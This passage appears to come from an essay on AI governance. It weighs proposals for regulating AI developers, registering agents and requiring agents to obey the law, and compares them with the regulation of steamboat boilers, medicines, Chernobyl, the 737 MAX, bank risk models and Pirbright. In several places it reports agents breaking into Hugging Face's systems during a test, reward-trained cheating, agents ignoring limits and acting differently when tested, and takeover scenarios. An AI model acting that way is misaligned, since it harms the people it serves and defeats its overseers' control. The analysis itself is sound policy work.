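Otto Barten, who works on reducing risks of human extinction, shares the critics' expectation but does not think alignment would be enough either. In *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (2023), he argues that people are safe only if nobody can ever build a powerful unaligned AI. One company's aligned system does not by itself stop another company from building a dangerous one.

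Yudkowsky once proposed that the first aligned superintelligence should perform a "pivotal act", something drastic that would prevent anyone from building an unsafe one. His example, which he offered only as a toy, was melting every advanced chip in the world. Barten notes that no leading laboratory says it plans such an act. Without one, governments would still need to keep unsafe developers away from the technology after somebody had solved alignment. Barten adds that a government able to exclude almost everyone could also exclude the leading laboratories, and so prevent the disaster even if nobody had solved alignment.

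If sixty developers could build powerful AI systems, and each had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.98^60, or about 70%. A law that made ten of them perfectly safe but did not reach the other fifty would lower that chance only to 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

The total risk is much lower if the safe systems can protect people from the unsafe ones. If they stop nine out of ten catastrophes, each of the fifty developers has only a 0.2% chance of causing one, and the total falls to about 10%. A reader of Barten's essay raised this objection, arguing that developers of aligned AI could find software flaws before attackers did, block biological weapons, and build up so much industry that no later rival could catch up. On this view, a permanent ban is necessary only if alignment fails.

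Barten replied that an aligned system would have to respect what people want, and that most people would be frightened by a huge expansion of its power and try to limit it. He also thinks an AI might become able to take over the world before it could build defences. He expects attack to beat defence, but calls this a bet. His claim that alignment would not reduce the danger depends on that bet, so it is too strong.

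Another reader objected that a government able to enforce such rules forever would have to be more stable than any in history, and could use the same powers against dissidents. Barten answered that companies could still build an advanced AI if they proved it safe, and that ordinary people would keep their freedoms. His answer leaves open who would restrain the enforcers. His plan also needs the inspections that Hanson thinks will become harder as training gets cheaper.

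### Aligned agents in groups

Even if every developer aligned its systems, the systems might still cause harm together. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment does not carry over from individual agents to a group. He cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow the written principles of Anthropic's Claude. Organisations of several agents met business goals more effectively than single agents, but their solutions scored worse on ethics. In a simulation by De Marzo and colleagues, agents that tended to conform moved a population to the opposite of the position each would have taken by default.

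Großmann admits that none of these studies shows that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The studies support the narrower claim that safety training for a single agent does not guarantee good behaviour in a group. One of the Hugging Face agents justified carrying on by noting that its peers were doing so, but training had already rewarded some of the agents' cheating, so they are not a clear example of aligned agents misbehaving in a group either.

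A group of agents can also overwhelm an institution when each one does something harmless. Sending hundreds of comments to a public consultation used to take a lot of time or money, and many offices rely on that to limit how many submissions they receive. If a million people each ask an agent to file one legitimate complaint, every agent may do just what its user and developer intend, and the office still cannot cope. Testing a single model would not reveal the problem. Großmann wants developers and the affected institutions to watch for such effects together and respond quickly. He also wants whoever deploys an agent or gives it resources to remain identifiable and accountable.

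### A register of agents

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, proposes using registers to identify AI models and agents. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), she writes that courts and regulators depend on registers of people, companies and cars, but the United States has no such register for AI models or agents. She disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology that ordinary legal methods can handle.

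Hadfield illustrates the need with a task that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, once set for future agents: turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. An agent might order stock, sign contracts and hire people. If it failed to pay a supplier, the supplier would need to know whom to sue. Companies have to register a name and an address for legal papers, and Hadfield wants governments to require something similar for agents. Each agent would have a lasting public identity, tied to a person or company responsible for it. If the law later let agents own property and be sued themselves, they would also need assets or insurance to pay claims.

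In 2023, she and two colleagues proposed a register for AI models. A developer that wanted to deploy a frontier model in a country would tell the government, in confidence, how large the model was, what data and computation went into it, how it was tested, and what risks the developer knew about. The model would not have to pass any test.

The enforcement is more unusual than the disclosure. Employers face penalties if they fail to check that a new employee may legally work, and Hadfield would similarly require commercial buyers of AI models, and anyone doing business with an agent, to check that the model or agent is registered. If the government suspended a registration, customers would have to stop using the model or dealing with the agent. Buyers might need software that checks a model's registration each time they use the model. The duty would also affect foreign developers, because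 commercial buyers in the country could not legally use an unregistered model.

The proposed model register would work best against agents that need honest people to trade with them. It would have done little in July 2026, when agents broke into Hugging Face's systems instead of doing business with the company. As proposed, it also would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased research model. A criminal could evade it too, by running a downloaded model under a human name. Even then, a register might help investigators, since websites could treat unregistered agents with more suspicion.

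### Agents that obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose putting legal duties on AI agents themselves. They argue that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to break important laws, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law, even when the people they serve tell them to. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users and willing to commit crimes for them. Earlier scholars imagined translating laws into computer code, but current models can read a statute and reason about it in ordinary language.

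This standard requires more than alignment with the developer or the user, because an agent that did exactly what a corrupt official intended would fail it. It also covers acts that no developer foresaw, since criminal law already forbids breaking into other people's computers by any method.

Enforcement would still have to work through people. A government could refuse to buy agents that had not been shown to obey the law, or hold whoever deployed them liable for their offences. With Hadfield's register, officials could also revoke the registration of an agent that broke the law or lacked the required training.

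Neither sanction gives developers a way to build such an agent. As the July break-in showed, an agent that recognises a limit may still ignore it. Developers would still have to solve the problem of reliable behaviour that they face now. The duty would also be hard to maintain in open-weight models. Großmann cites a study by Dev and colleagues which found that people can remove a published model's safety training relatively easily.

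### When rules on users make AI less safe

Placing duties further down the chain can also have an unwelcome effect on the developer. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study this with game theory in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The game has two companies, a general-purpose developer and a firm that adapts the developer's model for one use, such as summarising doctors' notes. A regulator moves first and sets a minimum level of safety for either or both. The companies then agree on how to split the revenue, and the developer chooses how safe to make the model. Finally, the firm either makes the model safer still or drops out. If it drops out, neither company earns anything.

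In the simplest version, safety is a single number and customers pay more for a safer product. Let *a* be the safety the developer provides and *s* the safety of the finished product. If the companies split the revenue evenly, their profits are

developer: *s*/2 − *a*²

firm: *s*/2 − (*s* − *a*)²

Because the costs are squared, each further improvement costs more than the last. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5, and earns 0.1875.

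Now the regulator requires the firm, but not the developer, to reach 0.49. The developer can stop spending on safety, and the firm must then provide all 0.49 at a cost of 0.2401. The firm's share of the revenue is 0.245, so it makes a tiny profit and stays in business. The developer earns 0.245 instead of 0.1875. The rule was meant to protect the product's safety but has lowered it from 0.5 to 0.49. With an even split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, so safety could fall by almost a quarter.

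Laufer and colleagues prove that under these cost assumptions, for any fixed split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule on the firm alone will backfire. A weak rule is one that requires less safety than the companies would have provided without it. If the regulator instead requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles to 1 and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. The companies could not have reached this result through a promise alone, because the firm moves last and would gain by doing less than it had agreed to.

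Downstream rules can still be effective despite this result. In the same example, a strict minimum of 1 on the firm alone would also bring safety to 1. The developer would provide about 0.29, just enough to keep the firm from dropping out, and would earn about 0.41 while the firm earned nothing. A regulator that cared only about safety might accept that, but few firms would enter a market where they earned nothing.

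Laufer cautions in Fast Company Middle East that the game does not measure the effect of any existing law. In the game, the firm can also replace whatever safety the developer leaves out. That may be reasonable for errors in medical summaries, but a small software company can hardly detect a tendency to deceive in another company's model, let alone remove it. If the developer cut back on work to prevent deception, the product could become much less safe than the example suggests, even if the firm spent as much as the law required.

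Unlike the firm in the game, the hospitals and DNA companies in Kapoor and Narayanan's plan do not share revenue with the developer, and their precautions do not keep its product on the market, so the developer has less to gain by leaving the work to them. It might still take less care if it expected others to catch its mistakes. The game therefore supports giving other people duties in addition to the developer's, as Hadfield's register of models would, but it also gives legislators a reason not to relieve the developer of its own duties in exchange.

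## Steamboat boilers and medicines: rules on firms that worked

In Laufer's game, companies know how to make a product safer and only have to decide how much to spend on it. In the 1820s, American steamboat builders did not know why boilers exploded, and a century later drug makers often could not explain how their medicines worked. Both products became much safer anyway, partly because federal law placed duties on the firms that sold or ran them.

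### The boiler experiments

A typical steamboat on the Mississippi and its tributaries came to carry up to seven iron boilers, each about 32 feet long, with quarter-inch walls and a fire at one end. When a boiler burst, engineers could only guess why. Some blamed careless crews. Others thought that the water split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded, or that water added to a hot boiler flashed into steam at enormous pressure.

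In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a society for applied science in Philadelphia, to look for the cause. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the work, drawing on a 1966 history by John G. Burke. Between 1831 and 1836, the Institute's team tested the rival theories, including by blowing up boilers in a quarry. It found that water did not decompose inside a boiler, and that injecting water into a hot one lowered the pressure. It also found that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure, so somebody had to check the metal as well as watch the pressure.

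Most boiler explosions happened at or near a dock. The pump that supplied the boilers with water ran off the boat's main shaft, so it stopped when the boat did, but the crew kept the fires burning so that they could leave again quickly. As the water level fell, the fire overheated the exposed metal and weakened it.

The Institute also sent Congress a draft law. It would have required every boiler to be tested at three times its normal working pressure, allowed only certain metals and set a minimum thickness for the plates (Mashaw 2008, *Administration and "The Democracy"*).

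### The Act of 1838

Alabama required steamboat inspections as early as 1826, and other states followed. But according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, these laws covered only travel within each state, and most boats crossed state lines. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Congress passed the first federal steamboat safety law that July, but it left out nearly all of the Institute's technical proposals.

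The Act required boiler inspections every six months, but the inspector only had to find the boilers "fit for use". Federal judges appointed the inspectors, whose income came from a $5 fee that the owner paid for each inspection. The owner of a boat that passed through several districts could choose the most lenient inspector.

Congress left the rest to the courts. If a boiler burst, the law presumed negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. A captain or engineer whose negligence killed someone could be charged with manslaughter, and in *United States v. Farnham* (1853) a federal court in New York held that prosecutors did not have to show wilful misconduct. But juries were less strict, and prosecutors brought only 18 cases in the Act's first ten years and won nine. Six of the nine people convicted had their penalties reduced or cancelled.

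Victims seldom sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages. Insurers had stopped covering losses from boiler explosions by 1842. Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, reviewed the Act in 1848 and reported claims that the presumption of negligence had driven responsible owners out of the business and left it to less responsible ones. This history weakens the case for relying mainly on liability to control AI, although a large AI developer can pay far more than a steamboat partnership could.

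Congress also wrote its own technical rule, which required iron rods or chains instead of hemp ropes to connect the rudder to the wheel, because a rope could burn through in a fire. The iron made boats so hard to steer that Congress dropped the rule in 1843.

### The Act of 1852

Commissioner Burke recommended stronger liability, including claims against shareholders, and hoped that insurers would impose their own safety standards. Congress instead passed a much longer law, which took effect in January 1853.

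Inspectors now had to test each boiler every year at one and a half times its working pressure. A boiler had to withstand 150 pounds per square inch to run at 100, and no boiler could run above 110. They tested with water, which barely compresses, so a boiler that failed usually leaked instead of exploding. The law also required good iron plate, an adequate supply of water, two safety valves (one of them locked away from the crew), and licences for engineers and pilots.

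The inspectors received a salary, could arrive without notice and could withhold or withdraw a licence. An owner could no longer escape one inspector's order by going to another district. Nine supervising inspectors met every year to write further rules, using reports of accidents from around the country. The Act required metal plugs that melt at a set temperature. When these caused trouble, the supervising inspectors banned boilers in which the steam pressed directly on the plugs. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) traces the failure of another government measure, a patented safety guard that the Treasury had introduced.

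### How much the 1852 Act achieved

In 1857 the Treasury reported that steamboat accidents killed 1,571 people in the five years before the Act and 315 in the five years after, a fall of 80%. But the first number came from newspapers and the second from inspectors. Mashaw notes that in the late 1850s newspapers counted nearly twice as many deaths as inspectors did. If newspapers exaggerated as much before the Act, the true fall would be about 60%.

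Langlois and colleagues have more consistent data for boiler explosions on the western rivers. Multiplying their yearly rates by their estimates of distance travelled gives these totals:

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1833–37, before the first Act | 45 | 437 | 22.0 |
| 1839–43, after the first Act | 39 | 316 | 8.1 |
| 1848–52, before the second Act | 69 | 899 | 10.6 |
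| 1853–57, after the second Act | 29 | 232 | 1.9 |

The totals are still uncertain. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, reports more than 700 deaths from explosions in the eight months before the Act, while the western data give 238 for all of 1852. The counts cover different waters, but that may not fully explain the difference.

The death rate per mile fell by 63% around the time of the 1838 Act, though almost nobody thought the Act had worked. Builders were already making boilers safer, and after allowing for this trend, Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect of the 1838 Act but a significant effect of the second Act.

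If the trend from before the Act had continued, there would have been an average of 0.64 explosions per 100 million person-miles from 1853 to 1860. The actual average was 0.24, down from 0.81 in the five years before the Act. The earlier trend therefore explains about 30% of the fall, which leaves at most 70% for the Act. There were 77% fewer explosions than projected in 1853 but only 42% fewer in 1860, so the Act may partly have brought forward improvements that were coming anyway.

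Even the 70% estimate may be too high. It comes from an unpublished first draft, and better pumps, which kept supplying the boilers with water while a boat was docked, spread just before the Act. Langlois and colleagues suggest the government may have done more for safety by funding and publishing research than by regulating.

Scholars also disagree about which part of the Act worked. Langlois and colleagues mostly credit the pressure tests, whereas Mashaw credits the permanent inspectors and their power over licences. The two explanations are compatible, since a pressure test does little good if the owner can choose an inspector who will not perform it properly.

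### Sixteen years of unused knowledge

The Institute had published its results by 1836, but Congress did not require regular pressure tests until 1852. From 1839 to 1852, boiler explosions killed more than 1,500 people on the western rivers alone. Some would have died under any law, but the sudden improvement in 1853 suggests that owners had been neglecting precautions that engineers already understood.

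The knowledge had hardly reached the people who needed it. Outside the Institute's own journal, only 500 copies of the report were printed, and arguments about the cause of explosions continued on the rivers. In 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of Commissioner Burke's report, which included long extracts from the experiments. Congress, however, had the Institute's draft law before it passed the 1838 Act, so ignorance does not explain its delay. France had had more advanced boiler rules since 1823.

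A legislature can require a known precaution before an accident shows the need for it, which can shorten delays like OpenAI's in disconnecting its training computers from the internet.

The 1852 Act depended on several conditions, and only some of them hold for AI:

- Engineers already knew much of what made a boiler safe. AI engineers know how to build barriers around a system but not how to align it reliably.
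- A cheap test measured the strength of the boiler directly, and a failure during the test did little harm. Nobody has a comparable measure of how far an agent will stay within its limits, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test.
- A boiler changed slowly between inspections. A developer can retrain a model or give it new tools within days.
- Inspectors did not depend on owners for their pay and could keep a boat out of service. Legislators could give AI inspectors the same independence and power.
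- Each explosion destroyed one boat, so inspectors could study the wreck and improve the rules. Most AI incidents so far have also been limited, but a strict loss of control would not be.

### The drug laws of 1938 and 1962

Medicines are a closer comparison in one respect, because drug regulators often approve products whose workings nobody fully understands. The first general federal drug law, in 1906, let the government remove a bad medicine from the market but not keep it from reaching the market.

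In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, without testing its safety, which the law then allowed. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. More than 100 people died, many of them children. A law passed the next year required manufacturers to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

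The second disaster happened mostly outside the United States. From the late 1950s, companies in dozens of countries sold thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. Around 10,000 babies were born with serious defects, often of the arms or legs. The drug never went on general sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence. She did not know about the birth defects when she first refused approval, but she could keep the drug off the market because the burden of proof was on the company.

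In 1962 Congress responded with the Kefauver–Harris Amendments, which required proof that a drug was effective as well as safe. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains that the new drug laws depended on progress in pharmacology and statistics as well as on public crises. Requiring proof of effectiveness would have meant little before researchers had a good way to test for it.

### Proof without an explanation

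They had found one in the controlled trial. Suppose 2,000 people with a dangerous heart disease volunteer to test a new pill. A computer randomly assigns half of them to the pill and half to a dummy that looks the same, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who gets which. Random assignment tends to balance the groups, even on traits nobody has thought to measure. After a year, 100 of the 1,000 people taking the dummy have died, compared with 70 of the 1,000 taking the pill.

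The death rates are 10% and 7%, a gap of 3 percentage points. Overall, 8.5% of the patients died. If the pill had no effect, the typical size of a gap due to chance (its standard error) would be

√(2 × 0.085 × 0.915 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0125

or 1.25 percentage points. The observed gap is 2.4 times as large, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Nothing in the calculation depends on what the pill does inside the body. Mashaw points out that companies spend billions of dollars on trials because scientists know too little biochemistry to predict a new drug's effects.

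Governments can therefore regulate some things that nobody understands. A regulator can reject drugs that don't work even if it can't explain why others do. But trials only separate good drugs from bad ones, so if chemists had no drug that worked, better trials would only confirm that.

Trials are also poor at finding rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, there is about a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 people taking it in a trial will suffer it. So regulators keep collecting reports after approval, when many more people take the drug, and can withdraw it. Some patients will be harmed first, but the harm comes one patient at a time, so the regulator can act on the early cases.

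A similar trial could test some AI safeguards. Researchers could randomly choose 100 of 200 companies to receive an extra program that monitors their coding agents, then count how often agents in each group deleted files without permission. Such errors are common enough to count, and companies can recover from them.

The method is much weaker for loss of control. A pill works the same way inside and outside a trial, but a model may be able to tell that it is being tested and behave differently. The calculation also assumes that one patient's death does not make another's more likely, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face influenced one another. Copies of one model share its flaws, so testing a thousand of them may provide much less evidence than testing a drug on a thousand patients. Nobody can estimate the rate of irreversible catastrophes by waiting for enough of them to happen.

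### Drug-style approval for frontier AI

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing plus a regulator's power to reject the product based on the results. That power gives companies a reason to test properly. Drug companies also earn more from new drugs than from old ones, so they want to stay on good terms with an agency whose approval they will need again. Frontier developers release new models even more often, which would give an AI regulator similar influence.

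The other conditions that Carpenter and Ezell identify are harder to meet:

| What approval requires | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A particular molecule | A model that developers and users can alter after approval |
| Identifiable companies | Sponsors that apply for approval | A few large developers, but perhaps many more if training gets cheaper |
| Tests that measure the risk | Known harms, such as liver damage, with established statistics | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
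| Testing that the regulator can see | Trials of registered drugs | Tests that developers often run in private |
| Development that is hard to hide | Licensed doctors, insurers and drug enforcement | Large training runs that data centres could report, but smaller ones that might escape notice |

The third condition is the most serious obstacle to securing control. Embedded evaluators could see a developer's private tests, and a law could require a new approval whenever a model changed substantially, but the regulator still wouldn't know which test results showed that a system would stay under control. Carpenter and Ezell likewise say that the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk, along with the difficulty of enforcing the rules, is perhaps the greatest impediment.

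A regulator would also have to act earlier than the FDA does. A failed drug poses little danger while it sits on a shelf, but thieves can copy an AI model even if its developer never releases it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether companies should need approval for large training runs as well as for release.

Even drug regulators have trouble getting companies to finish promised studies once a drug is approved. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had promised 85 further studies, but five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments and submitted another eight for review. An AI regulator that allowed a release in return for promised safety research could have the same problem, and the developer might replace the model several times within five years.

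Carpenter and Ezell leave open whether approval could work for AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and they think lighter rules, such as incident reporting, could help regulators learn which risks to measure. The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 followed disasters that legislators had time to learn from, but Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst AI risks might create conditions that are hard to escape.

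## Reactors, airliners, bank models and a virus laboratory: rules on operators that failed

The steamboat and drug laws worked because firms eventually did what engineers and scientists already knew to be safe. Official rules also covered a Soviet nuclear plant, the maker of the Boeing 737 MAX, German banks and a virus laboratory in southern England, but failed to contain the hazards. In each case, either the law did not change what the operator did or the operator did not know how to control the technology.

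### Chernobyl

On April 26, 1986, a test destroyed the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, lists 30 operators and firefighters killed, about 5,000 later cases of thyroid cancer and about 350,000 people evacuated.

That August, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the staff had broken the rules in an extremely improbable combination. Six years later, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised that verdict in the agency's report *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7. It still criticises the operators, but it puts much more weight on the reactor's design and on the officials who approved it. Some of the supposed violations had broken no rule. For example, the Soviet experts had said that the rules forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts, but no such rule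 existed until after the accident.

The reactor used graphite to slow neutrons, which kept the chain reaction going, and water to carry away heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons. Steam absorbs fewer, so when the water boiled, the reaction sped up, produced more heat and boiled more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, where the voids are steam bubbles.

The feedback could raise power faster than anyone could respond. A small share of the neutrons in a reactor, written β, appear seconds late, and this delay keeps changes in power slow enough to control. If a change adds more than one β of reactivity (the tendency of the reaction to grow), power can multiply without the late neutrons. In a reactor of this type with partly used fuel, a complete loss of water would have added four or five β. But the designers had concluded in their safety analysis that losing the water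 would shut the reactor down.

Operators slow a reactor by lowering rods that absorb neutrons. Most of the rods at Chernobyl had a length of graphite below the absorbing section. When an operator pulled such a rod all the way up, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came back down, the graphite displaced that water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so an emergency shutdown could begin by speeding up the reaction at the bottom of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

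The size of this effect depended on how much of the absorbing rods was already in the core. Later research found that with the equivalent of about 30 rods in the core, a shutdown cut the reaction strongly. With 15, the minimum in the operating rules, a shutdown did little in the first six seconds, and with 7 it accelerated the reaction for eight seconds. The operators could not easily check this number, because the computer that calculated it was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. They thought it mattered only for balancing power across the core.

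On the night of the accident, the staff were testing whether a turbine slowing to a stop could power the plant's pumps. They couldn't bring the reactor up to the planned 700 megawatts, so they changed the plan on the spot and ran the test at 200, with almost all the control rods out of the core. An emergency shutdown then sent the rods back in. INSAG-7 does not establish exactly what started the power surge, but it identifies the falling rods as a probable decisive factor.

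Soviet rules from 1974 should have prevented this. They required the emergency system to stop the chain reaction quickly and reliably whenever someone pressed the button. If a rise in power could ever cause a further rise, the designers had to prove explicitly that the reactor would still be safe. The designers also had to list every departure from the rules and get the state committee for nuclear safety to authorise it. They listed none, and in 1975 three state committees approved their safety report.

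The plant's operator and every organization that could have objected to its decisions were part of the state. Until 1984, the nuclear safety committee was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. A fine would only have moved money from one part of the government to another. If a government took over frontier AI development, as some people propose, its regulator could be in the same position.

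Engineers discovered the flaw in the rods in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the fourth reactor at Chernobyl. They proposed limiting how far operators could withdraw the rods, and a new design without the water at the bottom. The chief designer told the other plants that changes would come but made none, apparently because people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. Within a month and a half of the accident, the authorities announced improvements that included keeping the rods partly inserted.

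Chernobyl was therefore mainly a failure to make the designers and operators follow the law. Some knowledge was also missing, because nobody had calculated how the void coefficient behaved below half power, and computer models that could simulate the whole core became available only shortly before the accident. But stopping the rods from going all the way up did not require such a model.

*If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Shariatmadari, 2025) quotes Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a halt to superintelligence, using Chernobyl as an example of people minimising and ignoring a catastrophic risk. INSAG-7 supports that point. It gives less support to their main argument, that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, because engineers had proposed a fix for the rods more than two years before the accident. The case suggests that institutions may fail to use a method of control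 even after someone has found it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. The new model tended to pitch up, so Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. On both flights a single faulty sensor made MCAS force the plane into repeated dives until the pilots could not pull out, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane*.

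Aircraft engineers have long guarded against this kind of fault by using more than one sensor. Suppose a sensor misreads on one flight in 100,000, and the world's airlines fly the model 500,000 times a year. Software that relies on one sensor will act on a false reading about five times a year. If the software acts only when two sensors agree, and they fail independently, both will misread once in 10 billion flights, or about once in 20,000 years. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required MCAS to use two sensors before letting the aircraft fly again, according to KSL's *US House report*.

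A manufacturer needs FAA certification before airlines can use a new design, which makes aviation one of the strictest licensing systems in the world. But the FAA let Boeing employees do some of the certification work, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The House Transportation Committee spent 18 months investigating the 737 MAX. Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification* attributes the findings to the committee's Democratic majority.

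Boeing's chief project engineer approved the design of MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly, as Roll Call (2020) reports from the committee's findings. Managers had put up countdown clocks to remind staff of the schedule. The company also concealed MCAS from the pilots who would have to correct its errors.

FAA managers overruled the agency's own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA had the expertise that people worry AI regulators would lack, but in these cases its managers did not support the experts. Amodei's proposal to test frontier models is based on the FAA, so officials who judged a model unsafe could be overruled in the same way.

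Boeing had test data showing that pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to a false activation, while federal guidelines assumed they would need four. According to Courthouse News, the committee called it inexcusable that Boeing had withheld the data, but acknowledged that no rule had required the company to share them.

Boeing's engineers understood a precaution that would have made the design safer, and it was physically feasible. The rules did not get Boeing to use it, partly because the FAA gave in and partly because the rules required too little.

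### Banks that measured their own risk

A bank makes loans mostly with other people's money. Its own capital absorbs the first losses, so regulators set a minimum for that capital and require more when the loans are riskier. Older rules gave each broad class of loan a fixed risk weight. Under newer rules, a bank could use its own statistical models to estimate how likely its borrowers were to default, and those estimates determined how much capital it needed.

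Suppose a bank must hold capital equal to 8% of a loan's value multiplied by its risk weight. At a fixed weight of 100%, loans of €1 billion require €80 million in capital. If the bank's model rates the borrowers safe enough for a 50% weight, the bank needs only €40 million and can use the other €40 million to lend more. The regulator wanted capital to follow risk more closely, but the rule also gave the bank a reason to prefer a model that made its borrowers look safe.

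German banks moved to their own models in stages, and *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used records of individual loans to study the effect. An earlier version of the paper reports that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the models had estimated. For a group of loans with a predicted default rate of 1%, that would mean a true rate of 1.5% to 2%, and losses 1.5 to 2 times as large as expected.

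Loans under the model-based approach also defaulted more often and lost more money than loans under the older approach, yet they carried lower risk weights. Honest error could explain some of this, since the models were new. But banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they had noticed a risk they did not report to the regulator. In the published paper, Behn and colleagues found that the banks that gained most from underreporting risk also did it most. Large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones.

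The banks followed the procedure, but the law rewarded them for reporting low risk, and a supervisor could not easily tell a careful model from one that merely suited the bank. In a summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for stability. A fixed risk weight is crude, but a bank cannot lower it by changing its own estimates.

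The same incentive arises in AI regulation when a developer measures the risk that determines its duties. Suppose a law requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of hacking skill. A developer that designs its own test will save money if the test is too hard or gives the model too little time, even if the developer reports the score honestly. Embedded evaluators might notice a badly chosen test, but they would have to understand it about as well as the developer does.

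Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has suggested financial regulation as an example for AI. President Trump put him in charge of a federal AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, 2026. According to El Cronista, Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that financial regulators, including his former agency and the Federal Reserve, had developed risk models with the industry.

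The German evidence is a warning about that pattern but does not rule it out. It concerns one kind of model in one country, and supervisors who helped build a model might be harder to mislead than those who only approved it. A larger difference is that banks must hold the capital the rules require, whereas the AI companies' September accord with the White House is voluntary. El Cronista notes that Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

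Bad models can also be caught in finance, because many borrowers default every year and anybody with access to the records can compare predictions with results, as Behn and colleagues did. As with drug trials, this works for common failures but not for catastrophic losses of control. If a developer put the chance of such a loss at one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the error could go uncorrected until control was lost.

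### Pirbright

Pirbright, in Surrey, was the only site in the United Kingdom licensed to handle live foot-and-mouth virus, which spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs. It housed a laboratory of the government's Institute for Animal Health and a vaccine factory owned by Merial. In August 2007, cattle on a nearby farm fell ill with a strain that both had been using. The Institute had used it in small experiments, while Merial had been growing 12,000 litres of it.

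The official review, *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007), found no fault with the laboratories' main barriers, such as the air filters, but identified the waste water system as the weak point. Each organisation disinfected its own waste, which then ran through a shared drain to a treatment plant that killed any remaining virus. Government inspectors knew that some live virus might survive the first stage, so they counted the drain as part of the site's strictest level of containment.

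But the drain was old and very likely leaked. Spratt thought the virus had most likely escaped into the soil and then reached the farm on contractors' vehicles, though he stressed that the route might never be known. He could not tell with confidence whether the virus had come from Merial or the Institute.

Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007) says a separate investigation by the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace safety regulator, found that live virus had probably entered the drain from Merial, although the company had met its duty to pre-treat the waste. Merial could comply with that rule and still pass the hazard on to a defective pipe. Merial's site director told Spratt that the waste probably contained live virus. The safety officer at the Institute, which ran the treatment plant, apparently did not know this.

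The Institute, Merial and the environment department, Defra, knew how to repair the drains and had talked for years about replacing the pipes, but nobody had provided the money. Defra licensed and inspected the site, and it paid for about 65% of the Institute's work there, so enforcing the licence strictly would have stopped research it was funding. Pirbright was another failure to make operators do what the law required, and the regulator was partly responsible.

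Once the virus had reached the farm, no rule on the site could control it. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008) reports that within hours of the first positive test, the government banned livestock movements nationwide and set up zones of three and ten kilometres around the farm. It had the infected animals killed, and on September 8 the chief veterinary officer declared the outbreak over.

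A new case appeared four days later, outside the old zone. Genetic analysis of the virus suggested that the authorities had missed an infected farm in between. They found one on September 17, during routine checks, and later research showed that the virus had spread from there to the other new cases. Nobody has established how it travelled the 16 kilometres to that farm. The outbreak infected eight premises in all and harmed farmers who had never held a licence to keep the virus. Farmers in Scotland and Wales, far from any infection, lost money because they could not bring their sheep down from the hills to market.

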